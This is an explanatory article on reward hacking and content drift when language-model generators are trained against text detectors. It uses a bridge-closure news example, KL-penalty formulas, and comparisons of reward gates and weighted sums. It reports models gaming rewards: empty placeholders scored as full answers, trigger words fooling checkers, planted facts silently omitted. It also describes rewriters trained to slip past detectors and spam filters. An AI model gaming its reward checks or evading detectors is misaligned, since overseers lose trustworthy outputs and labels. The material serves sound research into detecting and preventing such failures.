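# Reward hacking and content drift in text generators trained against detectors

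## How a generator is trained against a text detector

A text detector is a model that assigns a passage a label, such as "machine-written", "fake news" or "hallucinated" (meaning that a language model stated something its source does not support). Detectors learn from labelled examples, but they soon learn little more from easy ones. Some researchers therefore train a language model, the generator, to write passages that the detector mislabels, and then train the detector on those passages. The further the detector's output is from the correct label, the higher the generator's reward.

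A generator's text is normally meant to include specific content, such as a given fact or a deliberately planted error. If the reward depends only on the detector's verdict, the generator can score well by leaving that content out. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers meant to reward. Content drift is a broader term for any loss or change of the intended content, whether during training or over repeated rewriting.

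### One round of training

Suppose a generator has to write a short news item saying that the Harbour Bridge will close for six weeks from Monday. This is the seed fact, the specific content, true or false, that the text must convey. In the simplest version, the detector distinguishes machine-written items from items by journalists. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a human wrote the item.

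The round begins with a prompt containing the seed fact and an instruction to write the item. The generator answers this prompt several times, say four. The four items differ because a language model draws each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words. The detector then scores the items, for example 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

In the simplest design, the detector's score alone is the reward. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a paraphraser against a detector of machine-written text, using the detector's probability that a paraphrase is human-written as the paraphraser's reward.

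The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the complete text, and the policy is the model itself. The reward normally covers the whole text, so if the fourth bridge item scores 0.9, the score doesn't show which sentence earned it or whether "six weeks" helped or hurt.

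A score of 0.9 also needs something to compare it with. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compares each text with the others written for the same prompt:

> advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The four bridge items have an average reward of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.27, so their advantages are roughly −0.9, −0.6, −0.2 and +1.7. The update makes the generator more likely to write texts like the fourth item and less likely to write texts like the other three. This includes the third item, which fooled the detector better than the first two but still earned a reward below the group average. If all four had scored the same, the generator would have learned nothing from the group. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), typically uses an extra component that learns to predict the expected reward, as the tutorial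 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. GRPO uses the group average instead.

Left to itself, this procedure can push a language model a long way from ordinary writing. Lambert's examples of over-optimization include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Designers keep a frozen copy of the generator from before the training, the reference model, and train the generator to maximise

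> average reward − β × KL(generator ‖ reference)

The training program estimates the KL term from texts that the generator has just written. For each text, it takes the logarithm of the probability the generator gives the text and subtracts the logarithm of the probability the reference model gives it, then averages the results. If the two models give every text the same probability, the term is zero. A text that is ten times as probable under the generator as under the reference model counts as about 2.3 in the average, the natural logarithm of ten. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as intended to prevent reward hacking and notes that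 some recent training runs leave it out.

In co-training, the designers alternate between training the generator and training the detector. After each round of generator training, they freeze the generator, collect its new items, label them "machine-written", mix them with items by journalists and train the detector to tell the two apart. They then use the updated detector in the next round of generator training.

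Some generators are trained without reinforcement learning. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a fake-news system that shares its name with the 2023 one, turns the detector's judgement into written criticism and adds it to the generator's next prompt. It also fine-tunes the generator on rewrites that fooled the detector, with a KL penalty towards the original model. Ma, Liu and colleagues say they avoided reinforcement learning partly because earlier text generators trained with it were often unstable and suffered mode collapse, in which a generator converges on a few outputs whatever the input. The selection pressure is still much the same, because the rewrites that the detector classifies as real news are the ones that shape later rewrites.

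### What the generator has to preserve

The bridge example changes with the kind of detector, and so does the content that matters.

A generator trained against a detector of machine-written text usually receives a text from another language model and must paraphrase it without changing its meaning. If the original announces a six-week closure from Monday, the paraphrase should too. The detector estimates only who or what wrote the text, not whether the closure is real.

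A fake-news detector needs false articles to learn from, so the generator must preserve a false claim in its output. Ma and colleagues define the task as rewriting a real story to alter specific factual claims while keeping the event and the journalistic tone. For example, if the real article reports six weeks, the generator might have to report six months. These goals conflict, because a rewrite that stays closer to its source is more convincing but has less room for the alteration. A rewrite that reverts to "six weeks" closely imitates real news but is useless as a fake because the claim is no longer false.

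Hallucination detectors compare a claim with a document. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts its document or cannot be verified from it. Suppose the council's notice says the bridge will be closed for six weeks, and the question is how long the closure will last. "Six months" contradicts the notice. "Six weeks, because inspectors found cracks in a cable" is unsupported if the notice doesn't mention cables, even if the cracks exist. The generator must produce a plausible answer of one of these two kinds. It fails the task if its answer is correct, or if it avoids the question with an answer that is neither correct nor wrong, such as "the council has published details of the closure".

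### Why defenders do this, and what lost content costs them

All three systems named so far train a model to deceive detectors in order to build a better detector.

People who want to get past a detector revise their text. Hu and colleagues started from the finding that a language model used as a paraphraser could get machine-written text past several existing detectors. Detectors were unreliable even on text that had not been paraphrased. OpenAI reported that its classifier at the time correctly identified 26% of machine-written English texts in a set of difficult cases and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It withdrew the classifier in July 2023. Ma and colleagues argue that fake news attackers also probe a detector and refine their rewrites, so a detector trained only once falls behind.

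Training data is also scarce because human annotators are expensive, particularly when they have to check every claim in an answer against a long document. A language model can supply examples cheaply, but a fixed one keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Yang and colleagues argue that detectors trained on such examples soon stop improving because the hallucinations become too easy to detect. A generator that adapts to the detector should keep the examples hard.

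This training depends on correct labels, but usually nobody checks them by reading each generated text. Instead, the label comes from the instruction given to the generator. Ma and colleagues label every generated article as fake because the generator was instructed to alter the facts, and Yang and colleagues likewise label everything from their generator as hallucinated. If the generator leaves out the planted content, the text still gets the same label. This creates a label error, a training example whose label does not fit its text.

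Suppose a fake-news generator was supposed to write the false "six months" but wrote the accurate "six weeks". The detector correctly rates the item as probably real. The training program records this as a success, rewards the generator, and adds the item to the detector's next training set with the label "fake". This trains the detector to rate accurate reporting as more likely to be fake.

These labelling errors are worse than random annotation mistakes, which affect all kinds of examples and partly cancel out. The labelling errors fall on the texts that the detector judged correctly and with the most confidence, because those texts earned the generator the most reward, and the generator then produces more of them. Yang and colleagues identify this as the common failure in their setting. The generator gives a faithful answer, receives a high reward, and puts a wrong label into the detector's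 training data. It is harder to know how often this happens elsewhere. Ma and colleagues leave a human check of the factual alterations in their generated articles to future work, so the share of their "fake" articles that are in fact false is unknown.

The damage is milder with machine-written text. A paraphrase that no longer mentions the bridge closure is still machine-written, so the label that Hu and colleagues give it remains correct, but it is a less relevant training example. Somebody who wants to pass off a machine-written news item as their own needs the paraphrase to keep the news. A detector trained on paraphrases with the content missing is therefore trained on texts that such a person would not use, and the rate at which those paraphrases escape detection overstates how often useful ones would.

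### Reward hacking without lost content, and lost content without a reward

It is tempting to treat a missing seed fact as proof of reward hacking. The two often come together, but each also occurs alone.

Reward hacking involves a gap between the true reward, which would measure what the designers want but which they normally cannot compute, and the proxy reward, the number that the training program actually uses. In detector training, the proxy is the detector's verdict. The telltale sign of reward hacking is that the two rewards diverge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a case in a model trained on reasoning problems, where the reward came from the model's own answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the generator had found ways to get a "yes" for wrong solutions.

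Sometimes a generator drops the content altogether. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a generator proposed scientific ideas, and a judge model compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit empty placeholders, such as "your answer here". The judge filled in the missing ideas from the abstracts and gave the placeholders full marks. The researchers discovered this by reading the top-scoring samples.

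But a generator can also hack a reward while including every required item. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) trained a generator to write scientific abstracts that matched eight specified attributes, including the research area, the organism and the sample size. One output was a very short summary that mentioned all eight. It scored eight out of eight because the scoring treated each attribute separately, even though it was nothing like a proper abstract. Similarly, in the bridge example, checking that the words "six weeks" appear would not guarantee a usable news item.

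Content drift can occur with no reward, no detector and no model in training. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the tenth version had a bus fined $50,000 over a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there had been an explosion.

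Rephrasing within English had a similar effect. The researchers had models rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly, with instructions to keep the full meaning, and compared the facts in each version with the original. Factual accuracy declined steadily and had not clearly levelled off after a hundred rounds. In the translation tests, drift was small when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai, and both stricter instructions and less random sampling reduced it. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to larger or newer systems.

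Drift can have a direction, so a reader who sees only the final texts might well mistake it for the effect of a reward. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how certain a text sounds and found that as models repeatedly paraphrased medical writing, more and more versions sounded more certain than the source. Shifts toward less certainty stayed roughly flat, below 15% for four of the five models.

If a trained generator's news items omit the six-week closure, content has been lost, but the detector reward may not be the cause. Comparing the generator with its untrained version on the same prompts can help identify the cause. If the untrained model omits the closure just as often, the problem is in the model or the instruction, and changing the reward may do little to fix it. If omissions become more common as the detector reward rises, reward hacking is the more likely explanation.

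## Why the reward favours leaving the fact out

How far training pushes a generator towards omitting the planted fact depends on how often the untrained model already omits it, how much more reward an omission gets, and how strong the KL penalty is. One formula combines these quantities and shows which remedies should work.

### A detector that never receives the instruction

In the fake-news version of the bridge example, the generator has to write "six months" instead of "six weeks". Call this instruction x and the article y. A fake-news detector takes y and returns D(y), its estimate of the probability that the article is real. Since x is not an input, the detector cannot penalise a mismatch between the instruction and the article. An accurate report of the six-week closure gets the same score whether the generator was told to write "six weeks" or "six months".

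The planted claim lowers the generator's reward, even though the generator must include it, because designers train a fake-news detector to give articles with false claims a low score.

Researchers who generate images have already dealt with the missing input. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while a second, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the real training data. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks an extra input, the condition. In one experiment the condition was a digit from 0 to 9, which the generator had to draw. A discriminator D(y) that receives only the picture accepts any well-drawn digit. If it also receives the condition, as in D(x, y), it can reject a well-drawn 3 when the condition was 7. *Bidirectional Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) states that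 the generator then has to use the condition to fool the discriminator.

A discriminator may not learn to use the condition even when it is supplied. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) points out that the usual training data pair real images with matching captions and generated images with arbitrary ones. The data contain no real images with the wrong caption, so nothing directly teaches the discriminator what a mismatch is. The paper therefore adds such pairs and labels them fake. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) does much the same by shuffling the conditions among the training examples.

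Some rewards for language models already work this way. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), for instance, the learned reward takes both the question and the answer. But a fake-news detector can't take the instruction as input, because its users have only the article, and because a detector trained with the instruction "change six weeks to six months" could get the correct label from the instruction alone. A separate check that runs only during training has to compare the instruction with the article.

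A hallucination detector receives the source document but not the instruction to get the answer wrong. The document doesn't solve the problem, because it supports the accurate answer.

### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

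> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average rewards that policy π earns under R₁ and R₂. If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, the pair is hackable when some change of policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single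 thing that remains. A detector reward doesn't meet this condition, because an article without the planted claim is useless as a fake, however convincing it is.

Unlike the robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't, a language model draws its text at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such random policies, excluding rewards that give every policy the same value, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. This condition is much stricter than the one for the robot, and it makes almost any detector reward hackable in the formal sense.

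Hackability means only that a harmful change of policy exists, even if training never reaches it. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. A KL penalty limits the optimisation, and its effect is easy to calculate.

### The best generator under a KL penalty

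Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method for training language models on human preferences, give a formula for the generator that best trades reward against the KL penalty:

> π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The best generator starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For instruction x, it gives article y the probability π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x), where π_ref(y|x) is the article's probability under the reference model, r(x, y) is its reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that instruction add up to one.

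The proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in a few lines, solves this formula for r and substitutes the result into the training objective. For any generator π, the objective becomes

> β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is never above zero and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the single best generator. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

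With a text-only detector, r(x, y) is D(y), so the exponential factor doesn't depend on the instruction. Training then favours the same articles whatever the instruction was, and only the reference model's probabilities still connect the article with the instruction. As β approaches zero, this connection weakens until the generator produces the detector's highest-scoring text for every prompt, which is called mode collapse.

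Rafailov and colleagues also show that adding an amount that depends only on the instruction leaves the best generator unchanged. Only differences in reward between articles for the same instruction matter. Suppose that articles fall into two classes, with and without the planted fact, and that every article in a class earns the same reward. The formula then reduces to

> odds of omission after training = odds of omission before training × exp(gap ÷ β)

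where the gap is the reward without the fact minus the reward with it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The reference model omits the planted fact 5% of the time, so the odds of omission are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. The detector gives articles with the false "six months" a score of 0.1 and articles without it a score of 0.9, a difference of 0.8.

With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(8), about 2,981. This raises the odds of omission to about 157 to 1, so the trained generator omits the fact 99.4% of the time. With β = 0.5, the factor is exp(1.6), just under 5, and the generator omits the fact 20.7% of the time.

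*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability to only two policies, the reference model and the trained one. At β = 0.1, training raises the average detector score (the proxy reward) from 0.14 to 0.89 and cuts the share of articles with the planted fact (the true reward) from 95% to 0.6%. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable under the same two-policy comparison.

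A stronger KL penalty reduces the damage but can't remove it. As long as leaving the fact out gets a higher reward, the factor exceeds 1 and the trained generator omits it more often than the reference model did. Keeping omission below 10% in this example would require a β of about 1.1, eleven times the original value. At that strength, the generator would also learn little about fooling the detector, which was the purpose of the training.

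Other remedies change the reward itself. Designers can add a similarity score, which measures how close an article is to a text with the intended content. Suppose that it is 0.97 with the fact and 0.93 without it. They can also use a reward gate, which withholds the detector reward if a check finds the fact missing. At β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Reward | With the fact | Without it | Factor on the odds | Omission after training |
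|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector score alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2,981 | 99.4% |
| Plus similarity, weight 1 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| Plus similarity, weight 20 | 19.50 | 19.50 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Multiplied by similarity | 0.097 | 0.837 | 1,636 | 98.9% |
| Perfect gate | 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| Gate that randomly misses 10% of omissions | 0.10 | 0.09 on average | 0.90 | 4.5% |

### Why adding a similarity score does so little

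Leaving out the fact lowers the similarity score by 0.04 and raises the detector reward by 0.8. At weight 1, the similarity score barely reduces the incentive to leave it out. The loss matches the gain only at weight 20, because 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and even then the generator only returns to the reference model's 5%.

A weight of 20 also makes an extra 0.05 of similarity worth as much as moving the detector's score from 0 to 1. The generator then does best by copying the comparison text, and the detector hardly influences what it writes. The 0.04 is an assumption, and real similarity measures differ in how much their scores drop when a fact is missing.

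*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports the same trouble with scales in training image generators. It combined a yes-or-no reward for following the prompt with a preference score on a different scale, and the relative weight was extremely hard to tune. *GDPO* (2026) describes a further problem with GRPO, which adds the rewards together before it compares the texts in a group, so different combinations of rewards can have the same total. If fooling the detector and including the fact each earn one point, an article that only fools the detector gets exactly the same advantage as one that only includes the fact.

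*GDPO* proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. In the bridge example, which has only two classes of article, the normalised detector and similarity scores would be equal and opposite, so any similarity weight above 1 would favour including the fact. Real similarity scores also vary with wording, which would make the two classes harder to tell apart. Still, *Arena-T2I Hard* found that training on either reward alone made the other worse, while the normalised combination improved both.

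### What a gate changes

A gate multiplies the detector reward by 1 if the fact is present and by 0 if it isn't. An article that omits the fact then gets no reward, however well it fools the detector, while articles that include it keep their full detector reward. Yang and colleagues build gates into the reward for their hallucination generator.

Even with a perfect gate, 1.9% of articles in the example omit the fact, because articles that include it get a reward of only 0.1, which is not much better than the zero for omitting it. Giving omissions a reward of −0.5 instead would cut the rate to about 0.01%.

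The gate works because its value drops from 1 to 0 when the fact is left out. The similarity score drops only from 0.97 to 0.93, so multiplying the detector score by it leaves the omission rate at 98.9%. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying rewards is equivalent to gating when the gating reward is either 0 or 1. It also recommends multiplication as a softer gate for continuous rewards, where a strict cut-off may fail. That advice assumes the score falls substantially when the generator fails the task.

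Limited evidence from other tasks mostly favours gating rewards over summing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training a model with reinforcement learning, reports that reward hacking stopped once the secondary rewards depended on a correct answer. It advises designers to gate such rewards rather than keep adjusting their weights. *StructReward* (2026) applies the same principle to reasoning about images, so that partly correct steps cannot make up for a wrong final answer.

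*H²R* (2026) compared ways of combining a score for the final answer with a score for the reasoning on mathematics problems. A hard gate, which gave wrong answers no reward, led to 45.7% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for a softer gate and 39.1% for a plain weighted sum. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers had high reasoning scores. The theory predicts this ranking, but the percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate may have led by only two or three problems.

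It also matters which part of the reward the gate covers. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tested a gate that had no measurable effect. Each step of a solution earned the mean of seven quality scores, but if logic or factual accuracy scored below 0.5, the step earned the lower of those two scores instead. The total reward added these step rewards to an outcome reward with a weight of three. A step that failed the gate could still earn some reward, and the gate did not affect the outcome reward. In the bridge example, the equivalent mistake would be to gate the similarity score but not the detector reward.

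A gate can also stop the generator from learning at all. *What Broke & Why* warns that if almost every output fails the check, almost every reward is zero. A generator that already omits the fact 99.4% of the time will write four articles without it for about 97% of prompts. All four then earn zero, so under GRPO the generator learns nothing from that group. A gate added late in training may therefore do little for a long time. Suggested fixes are to fine-tune the model on good examples first, give partial credit, or start with easier tasks.

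### When the gate makes mistakes

The check behind a gate is usually another model or a set of rules, and it sometimes passes an article that lacks the fact. The result depends on which articles pass.

Suppose first that the gate misses 10% of omissions at random, with a fresh draw at every check. An omission gets a reward of 0.9 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 0.09. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analyses the same objective with noisy rewards, and the optimum there depends on the mean reward of each action. Here the mean for omission is slightly less than the 0.1 for including the fact, so the rate of omission falls from 5% to about 4.5%.

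Now suppose that the gate misses the same 10% every time, perhaps because those articles use a phrasing that the check misreads. The reference model writes such articles 0.5% of the time, and each earns the full 0.9. The remaining omissions, 4.5% of all articles, earn nothing. The formula gives each group a weight equal to its original share times exp(reward ÷ 0.1):

- omissions that always pass: 0.005 × exp(9) ≈ 40.5
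- omissions that never pass: 0.045 × exp(0) = 0.045
- articles with the fact: 0.95 × exp(1) ≈ 2.6

Omissions make up about 40.6 of a total of 43.1, or 94%. The gate has the same 10% error rate as before but is now almost useless. Random errors don't make one way of writing more likely to pass than another, so the generator learns nothing from them. If the errors are systematic, however, a particular kind of article passes every time, and training makes that kind more common. This can happen without the generator having any information about the gate, as long as it occasionally produces such an article for the reward to reinforce.

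Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in a checker that had the correct answers to arithmetic problems. A small language model learned to solve 85.6% of the problems with an accurate checker, and 82.2% with one that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers. But when the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number.

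A different trigger word, "Certainly", did less harm. The model learned to open with it but still solved the problem, reaching 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to conditional advantage, their term for whether outputs with the trigger tend to be better or worse than average, judged by the correct answers. For a gate that misses omissions, the trigger is an article without the planted fact, so its conditional advantage is always poor.

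They also varied how reliably the error occurred. When "python" worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error. Similarly, in the bridge example, the overall omission rate falls from 94% to 72% if the gate passes the favoured kind of omission 80% of the time, and to 16% if it does so 50% of the time.

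A low error rate before training is weak evidence that a checker will produce a good model. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side with a checker that accepted them on one side only. The second made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, apparently because it pushed every answer in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study they describe, five of ten training runs against a judge model collapsed, mostly because the generator learned to submit empty answers.

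Random errors are not always harmless, however. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for a reward of 0 or 1, where ρ⁺ is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of good outputs that it rejects:

> average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × correct reward

The first term is the same for all outputs, so it doesn't affect training. With both error rates at 10%, the reward gap between good and bad outputs shrinks to 80% of what it would be without errors, which mainly slows learning.

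A gate on a detector reward has less margin for error, because an omission that slips through earns 0.9 while a correct article earns only 0.1. If the gate misses 10% of omissions, they earn 0.09 on average. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of the articles that include the fact, their average reward falls to 0.09 too, and only the reference model's existing tendency to include the fact protects against omission. If it wrongly rejects more than 10%, omission earns more again.

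Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used estimated error rates to correct the training signal and found that this helped with both artificial and real checker errors (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*). This is a sensible remedy for random mistakes, but an overall error rate doesn't identify the articles that always pass, so a correction based on it would leave their advantage in place.

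### Letting an algorithm choose the weight

Designers can set a target for the content score and let the training procedure find the score's weight, instead of choosing the weight themselves. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study this approach, called constrained optimisation, in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. For the bridge story, training could maximise the detector reward minus the KL penalty, on condition that at least 99% of articles include the planted fact.

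The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on missing the target. The procedure raises λ when the generator falls short and lowers it when there is room to spare. For any fixed λ, the best generator has the same exponential form as before, with the reward

> detector reward + λ × content score

Enforcing a constraint means optimising a weighted sum with an adjustable weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that with a single constraint, this weight is the only number to search for. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that the resulting policy is unique.

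If the content score is 1 with the fact and 0 without it, reaching the 99% target takes a λ of about 0.97. The similarity score needed a weight of 20 just to get back to 95%. Both rewards are weighted sums, and the similarity score needs more weight only because it falls less when the fact is left out.

Constrained optimisation can't fix a weak content score, because somebody still has to choose the target, and a target that looks strict can still allow the fact to be left out. Articles that include the fact have a similarity score of 0.97, and articles that omit it have a score of 0.93, so a generator that omits the fact half the time exactly meets a required average of 0.95.

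A constraint on the average also allows failures to cluster. A generator could meet the 99% target while omitting the fact from every story of one awkward kind. A gate applies to each article separately, so it doesn't allow this, although its own mistakes can cluster too. If the content check always passes certain omissions, raising λ won't help, because those articles receive the same bonus as articles with the fact and keep their 0.8 advantage from the detector. They still make up 94% of the output.

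The method also has practical difficulties. Its guarantees require that some generator can meet the target with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. The generator and the multiplier also respond to each other's changes, which can make training circle around the solution. Standard guarantees often cover only the average over all training steps, but developers normally deploy the last model. Li and colleagues reduce the circling by correcting each update with a prediction of the next change. They prove that the last model converges to the optimum if the generator can represent any probability distribution, but for an actual neural network they prove only that it ends up close.

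### What the calculation assumes

These percentages describe a generator that has reached the optimum. Training stops earlier and can reinforce only what the generator writes. Articles that always pass the gate make up 0.5% of the reference model's output, so only about 2% of groups of four will contain any. If the reference model never writes them, the weakness may stay hidden. Egashira and colleagues saw this with a model already trained to follow instructions, which never wrote "python" and learned almost as if the checker were accurate. The 94% is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes the generator, not how soon it gets there.

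The calculation also assumes a fixed detector, but in co-training the scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would change after every round. Label errors would lower the detector's scores for accurate articles, which would reduce the reward for omission. The generator might then return to planting the false claim, but only because the detector had become worse at recognising accurate reporting.

Finally, assuming only two classes of article makes the training look more hopeless than it is. This assumption leaves out the articles that training is meant to find, which include the false claim and still fool the detector. Suppose the reference model writes such articles 1% of the time and they score 0.8. Without a gate, they would rise to about 7% of the output, and articles that omit the claim would make up the other 93%. With a perfect gate, they would make up 92%, and omissions would fall below 0.2%.

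## Failures seen in training logs

The formula gives the direction in which training pushes a generator, but it doesn't describe the generator's outputs during training. The earliest accounts of those outputs come from work on text GANs, which are generative adversarial networks that generate sentences.

### Text GANs and the loss of variety

An image generator learns from small corrections, such as making a pixel slightly lighter, but a text generator can't because there is usually no slightly changed version of a word. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead used the discriminator's score as a reinforcement learning reward, the same basic arrangement as a detector reward. The discriminator could score only complete texts, so *SeqGAN* estimated each word's value by finishing the text several times from that point and averaging the scores.

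SeqGAN first trains its generator to predict the next word of human text, a method called maximum-likelihood training, and then trains it against a discriminator. When 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged a mixed set of poems, they took SeqGAN's for human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a generator trained only by maximum likelihood and 60% for real poems. But when the generator was updated many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

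SeqGAN had no seed fact to convey, but its output could still lose variety. Early evaluations missed this loss because they scored only sentence quality, and a generator that repeats one good sentence can get a perfect score. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Language GANs Falling Short* with an ordinary maximum-likelihood model. They lowered its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, almost to zero, where such a model writes the same sequence over and over. It beat the published scores of SeqGAN and three later GANs on the quality test introduced in the SeqGAN paper.

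To compare the models more fairly, Caccia and colleagues measured quality and variety together at many temperatures. The maximum-likelihood model beat the GANs trained with reinforcement learning at every level of variety, on both artificial data and news text. It did so with less tuning, since the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and a sixth as many of the maximum-likelihood model.

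Training curves from one study of text GANs show that entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs, fell sharply as soon as training against the discriminator began. The study also found that most of the official text GAN programs were prone to extreme mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and this made the published results hard to reproduce. For one system, TextGAN, it lists a score of 0.96 out of 1 for the overlap between the system's own sentences, compared with 0.24 for real news sentences. The best GANs in its search over training settings had the lowest learning rates and a lot of maximum-likelihood training beforehand, so they had probably moved least from their starting point.

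*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) significantly narrowed the gap between text GANs and maximum-likelihood models, and a year later another text GAN was reported to outperform those models. That system is also relevant to why earlier text GANs collapsed.

### A spam rewriter that collapsed

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a generator to rewrite spam emails so that they kept their meaning but passed a fixed spam filter. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability that the message was legitimate and a similarity score between the original and the rewrite.

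Some of the rewrites replaced a suspicious word with a milder one of similar meaning, and others dropped the word. One original message announced that the reader had won a prize, and its rewrite read "you have won a ! !!". Removing the prize took out the point of the message and raised the filter's score, though not nearly enough for the message to pass as legitimate. When the filter's score had a high weight in the reward, the rewrite could lose the original meaning entirely. One lottery notice became a jumble of words about teenagers and health promotions.

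Later in training, the generator began to write strings of office vocabulary, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". Wong calls this style "Enronese", after the energy company whose emails were the legitimate examples in the dataset. Wong classes it as reward hacking because the filter's high confidence outweighed the penalty for lost similarity. The bridge example illustrates the same weakness of a weighted sum with invented numbers.

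Every run ended in complete mode collapse within one to four passes through the training data, with the generator producing repetitive, nearly meaningless words. This happened too quickly for Wong to evaluate the generator properly, so the paper has examples of each failure but no rates.

### Was the reward too sparse?

Wong suggests that the generator collapsed because the reward was too sparse, meaning that too few outputs received any. The explanation comes from *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017). Li, Monroe and colleagues trained a generator of conversational replies against a discriminator that was also learning. In their account, the generator happens to get worse for a few batches, and the discriminator then recognises nearly all of its replies as machine-generated. Every reply now receives a low reward, which shows that the replies are bad but not what a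 good one would look like. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce a good reply, so the generator has nothing to learn from.

*DAL* (2019) reports much the same for another dialogue system. In both cases the remedy was to alternate the adversarial updates with ordinary training on human replies, which supplied examples of good output directly.

The explanation only partly fits Wong's experiment. The spam filter never changed, so it couldn't have become better at recognising the generator's messages. But it was very confident from the start, which would also make rewards sparse. Wong tested this by training on the 171 spam messages that the filter was least sure about, a tenth of the set. The rewrites looked better for a while, but the generator still collapsed after several passes. If sparse rewards were the whole explanation, easier messages should have helped more.

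Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence against it in *ColdGANs*, the system they reported as outperforming maximum-likelihood training. They deliberately used a simple binary reward, 1 if the discriminator classified a text as human and 0 otherwise. Training still worked, provided that the generator started from a good model and favoured its more probable words when sampling.

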